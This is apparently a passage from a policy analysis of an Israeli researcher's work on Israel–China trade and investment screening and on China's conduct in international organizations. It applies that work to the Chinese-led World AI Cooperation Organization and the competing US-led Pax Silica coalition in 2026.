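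In December 2021, Ella concluded in *Trade in Goods and Services Between Israel and China* that Israel did not depend significantly on trade with China. The two countries exchanged $11.9 billion in goods in 2020, less than 11 percent of Israel's total. Trade in services was tiny. Israel sold about $54 million in computing and information services to China, compared with $7.5 billion to the United States.

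He was more worried about what the trade consisted of. Israel's exports to China were largely electronic components, mainly chips from Intel's Israeli factories, and China wanted to make its own chips. Ella also pointed out that China restricted imports of Australian wine, cereals and coal after Australia banned Huawei from its 5G network and called for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. He advised Israel to sell China a wider range of goods and to avoid relying on it alone for anything strategic.

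### What has happened since

In October 2022 Yair Lapid's government replaced the 2019 resolution. Israeli officials described the change as a response to two years of pressure from the Biden administration, according to Axios' *Scoop: Israel to increase reviews of foreign investments* (2022). The new resolution, published as the Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2022), made the Foreign Ministry a full member of the committee and let the committee request information from other government bodies. It also required tender committees to consult the committee in fields that regulators had marked as sensitive, much as Ella had recommended in 2019.

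The resolution is narrower than Axios's report that the committee would now review all investments above 20 percent of a company's value in a broad range of sectors. It uses the 20 percent figure to define which investors count as foreign, and the regulator still chooses whether to ask the committee for an opinion on investments outside tenders. The unchanged list of regulators still included none for high tech. State-owned buyers got no separate threshold, though the committee could now consider a foreign investor's other holdings in Israel.

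The cabinet also ordered the finance minister to publish draft legislation within 180 days that would let regulators consider national security. Israel still had no general foreign investment law in 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). According to the same guide, the committee published guidelines in August 2024 and has authority over some transactions that fall outside the existing foreign investment rules. If it does have that wider authority, it could now examine the AI start-up in the example, which the wording of the 2022 resolution doesn't allow.

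Iakimova (2024), in *Israel's Approach To Limitation Of Foreign Investments*, found that the committee had concentrated on Chinese deals, while Japanese and Indian investors faced no particular restrictions. That probably pleased Washington more than the equal treatment Ella had recommended would have.

Trade developed differently from investment. It reached $17.7 billion in 2022, fell in 2023 and recovered to $16.3 billion in 2024, according to INSS's *Trends in Israel–China Trade in 2024*. Tomer Fadlon (2024), also writing for INSS, attributed the 2023 fall more to weaker Israeli consumption and the end of the pandemic shopping boom than to any deliberate move away from China. Israel imported nearly five times as much from China as it exported there in 2024, up from less than twice as much in 2020. Ella was right to worry about exports, which by 2024 were more than 40 percent below their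 2018 peak. In an opinion piece for the newspaper *Maariv*, Mordechai Chaziza describes record trade alongside shrinking investment and asks whether Israel is becoming too dependent on Beijing.

Israel has had little trouble attracting investment from outside China. Foreign direct investment reached a record $26.2 billion in 2025, according to Globes' *Inward investment in Israel reaches record* (2026), though much of it came from a few very large deals, such as Google's purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz. The record weakens the argument that Israeli high tech needs Chinese capital, but it doesn't show that screening investment in start-ups would be harmless, because Israel has hardly tried it.

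In July 2026 the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru reported that American officials were pressing Israel to keep Chinese companies out of the Tel Aviv metro, the largest infrastructure project in the country's history. Earlier that month, Beijing had blocked a Chinese contractor from helping to build Israel's Sorek power station, which NEWSru says Israeli authorities consider critical to the energy system. Ella had warned about depending on Chinese companies for infrastructure, but his proposals were mostly about when Israel should refuse them, rather than cases like Sorek, where the Chinese government stops them from taking part.

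Israel has moved closer to the United States on technology. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and in November 2026 it joined other members in signing a declaration on protecting critical technologies, NEWSru reported.

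## What does his research on international organizations suggest about China and AI governance?

Ella's academic articles suggest that China stays in an international organization while the rules suit it or it has no better alternative. As its power grows, it bargains for a larger role, and once it has the means, it may build its own organization, usually while keeping its seat in the old one. Ella bases this on climate talks and development banks. It explains part of what China is now doing in AI governance, but an AI organization has much less to distribute than a bank.

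### China as a developing country

The 1992 UN climate convention lists the industrialized countries in its Annex I, and only countries on that list took on binding emission limits under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. China was not on the list. Ella (2017), in *China and the United Nations framework convention on climate change*, argues that this gave China the role of a developing country in the talks and made its reluctance to accept legally binding commitments look legitimate.

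It is hard to say how much difference the label made, because a fast-growing country that ran on coal would probably have resisted binding limits anyway. The 2015 Paris Agreement is a partial test, because it asks every country to set its own target, which made the old division less important. China has still kept the label. According to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, China treats the label as a matter of principle, tied to sovereignty and leadership of the Global South, even where it is willing to give up the benefits. That supports Ella's view that a category can give a country a role as well as an exemption.

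In *Categorization in International Organizations* (2020), Ella asked why some organizations sort their members into categories. He expected organizations to do this where members differ greatly in power or preferences, where governments are unsure how cooperation will turn out, and where the organization demands a lot of its members. To test this, he collected data on 156 organizations founded between 1868 and 2015 and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds that an organization sorts its members.

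Ella concluded that categories can be an alternative to keeping some states out. They reduce the burden of compliance for weaker members and show everyone in advance who will bear which burdens. His evidence is weaker on preferences than on power. When he added a measure of differing preferences to four of his models, it was not statistically significant. His sample also wasn't random. He chose from a list of 495 organizations and dropped those with too little information, which he acknowledges may bias the results.

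### The World Bank and a Chinese-led alternative

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China initiated, dates from December 2015. Ella's *Balancing Effectiveness with Geo-economic Interests in Multilateral Development Banks* (2021) compares its design with those of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. He argues that the AIIB's founders saw real faults in the existing banks and tried to correct them, but also wanted to serve the largest shareholders' interests and make the new bank attractive compared with its competitors. He found that power usually counts for more than effectiveness in such banks, though designers sometimes manage to combine the two.

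The two motives can be hard to tell apart. The AIIB doesn't attach policy conditions to its loans. This could be a way to win over borrowers who dislike the World Bank's demands, but Ella also mentions that infrastructure loans need such conditions much less. The AIIB didn't break with the World Bank completely, either. An AIIB official told Ella in March 2019 that the bank had no official system for sorting its members but unofficially used the World Bank's income groups when it approved loans.

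Ella's most recent article is about the World Bank. It uses the idea of cooptation, which Kruck and Zangl (2019) describe as a trade in which established powers give a rising power privileges in an institution in return for its support of that institution. In *Complex cooptation*, Ella and Press-Barnathan (2025) ask what happens to this bargain when more organizations work on the same problem. The rising power may then be able to turn to whichever organization treats it best, or shift rule-making from one organization to another.

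They divide China's membership of the World Bank since 1980 into three periods. During the Cold War, the bargain was stable because China was much weaker than the United States and had few alternatives. More organizations appeared afterwards, but they gave China only limited options, and it couldn't effectively move rule-making elsewhere. The AIIB then gave China its first real alternative, and the authors conclude that this threatens the bargain.

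"Threatens" is a reasonable word, because the bargain has not collapsed. Chinese companies also win many development bank contracts, which gives China a good reason to stay even though it has a bank of its own. The National Interest (2026), in an article critical of this arrangement, puts China's voting power in the World Bank at 5.03 percent in 2013. But Chinese firms won 29 percent of development bank contracts by value between the 2013 and 2022 fiscal years, compared with 2.4 percent for American firms, which bid less often.

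Other scholars put more weight on the terms of the bargain than on the alternatives to it. In *It pays to be generous*, Kruck and Zangl (2024) argue that a generous offer can turn a rival into a satisfied partner, while a stingy one can make the rivalry worse. E-IR's *Contested Multilateralism as Credible Signalling* applies similar reasoning to the AIIB, explaining it mainly as China's response to a reform of World Bank votes that gave it too little. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a poor offer gives a government a reason to look elsewhere and a credible alternative lets it do so. But they lead to different advice. The United States could have prevented the AIIB by giving up some votes if the terms matter most, whereas a better offer might only have delayed it if alternatives matter most.

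### When China joins, bargains or builds

The four articles suggest that China is likely to work within an organization that gives it a useful status, as the climate convention did, or one it still needs, as it needed the World Bank in the 1980s. It asks for more when its position lags behind its power. It builds something new when existing members won't concede enough and it has the means to attract others. Chin and Gallagher (2025), in *China and the Global Economic Order*, describe a similar progression in China's dealings with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, in which China mostly followed the rules for two decades, then pushed for changes from inside, and later also made rules outside them.

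This pattern comes from a handful of cases and leaves many questions open, such as how large the gap between power and position must be before China acts.

Ella also planned to study how China could gain influence through its own laws, without going through an international organization. His apparently unpublished project with Amit Sheniak on China's data and cybersecurity policy was subtitled "Expanding Soft Power through Legislation", and only that subtitle indicates its argument. China's 2021 law on personal information shows how a domestic law can have effects abroad, since it covers some foreign companies that handle the data of people in China.

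### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Ella has not published anything on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), so the comparison below is not his. INSS published a Hebrew paper on WAICO by Meni Vaknin in August 2026 (No. 2188 in its series).

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, and Xi Jinping announced the organization's creation the next day. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (*29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, AsiaOne, 2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in the fall. A foreign ministry spokesman said China was "taking the lead" in doing so (Mchunu, *China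 Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), which suggests that many other members had not yet ratified it.

The founding agreement commits WAICO to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organization a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, though WAICO is separate from the UN system.

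WAICO's powers are much less clear than its aims. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) lists its intended work as training, joint research, technical standards and wider access to AI. None of these requires the power to inspect a developer or punish a member. Vaknin also cites researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who found that WAICO had not yet settled its budget, working procedures or membership structure.

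At the same conference, Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. He also offered about 30 countries access to an AI-based weather warning system and proposed AI cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. These offers are useful, but they came from the Chinese government, which could provide all of them without WAICO.

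### The American response

American officials treated WAICO as a rival camp. In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft warned that countries that joined WAICO would probably lose their place in the American-led coalition, according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that every country had the right to choose its partners.

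The coalition is Pax Silica, the technology supply chain initiative that Israel helped found. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that it had about two dozen members at the time and that one of them, Kazakhstan, had also joined WAICO.

Washington had tried something similar with the AIIB. It opposed the bank and pressed other governments to stay out, but 57 countries became founding members (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*, 2024). Many were American allies, including most of Western Europe. Israel also joined, but Vaknin advises it not to join WAICO for now, partly because AI is much more central to the US–China rivalry than infrastructure loans were in 2015.

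The United States also has more leverage than it did in 2015, when a government could borrow from both banks and American officials had no easy way to punish it. In 2026 Washington can withhold advanced chips from countries that want them. That may help explain why WAICO has drawn most of its members from the Global South, although some of those countries want American chips too.

### A bank without money

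China proposed both WAICO and the AIIB, put their headquarters on its own territory and presented them as serving countries that existing institutions had neglected. China has also continued to work through older bodies. In July it submitted a position paper for a UN meeting on information security about "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country should choose its own path in technology. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, has adopted a declaration on AI cooperation. The version published in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine member states but not India, which is also a member. China avoids such omissions with a new organization made up of willing governments.

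But the cooptation argument doesn't fit the early stages of the AI case well. China was a member of the World Bank, wanted more voting power and then founded an alternative. AI had no comparable institution where China held a small share of the votes and could ask for more. The United States built Pax Silica largely to compete with China and didn't offer it even a modest role. WAICO therefore looks more like a response to exclusion than the result of a failed bargain.

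The argument fits the countries between the two powers better. *Cooptation in great power rivalries* (Heimann, Kruck and colleagues, 2024) includes "securing partners" among the purposes of cooptation, and both powers are now doing this. Kazakhstan is in a position similar to the one Ella and Press-Barnathan describe for China after 2015. It can choose between two organizations and ask each for better terms. On this reading, the American letter is an attempt to take away that choice.

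What either side can give Kazakhstan through WAICO is less clear. The AIIB has capital to lend and shares that carry votes. China holds roughly a quarter of those votes, enough to block the bank's most important decisions, which require three quarters. WAICO has no known budget, and its voting rules, if it has settled on any, are not public. The most valuable thing it could offer is access to Chinese AI, but Chinese companies already release many of their best models openly, so a government can download them without joining. WAICO membership is therefore worth much less than membership of a bank, which can refuse to lend to outsiders.

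This could change. Chinese officials have considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models, according to the same report on the American ultimatum. If they imposed restrictions, they could reserve the best models for WAICO members. They could also offer members cheap computing power. WAICO would then have privileges to trade for support, and Ella's work on the World Bank would be a much better guide to it.

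His work on categories might also become relevant. He expected organizations to sort their members under certain conditions, and WAICO meets two of them, since its members differ enormously in their AI abilities and nobody knows how the technology will develop. The missing condition is cooperation that requires a lot from members. WAICO mostly runs training courses, so it has little need to decide who counts as a developing country. If it required safety tests or contributions of computing power, its members would have to decide how much each should do. China would find it awkward to claim a developing country's exemptions because its best models are only months behind the American ones, though it could still claim to speak for the Global South.

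For now, the hardest safety questions are being handled outside WAICO. In July the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Shanghai Symphony* that American and Chinese officials planned to meet in September to work out common approaches to the risks of the most advanced models. The two governments with the strongest AI developers could discuss those risks directly, without WAICO's other members.
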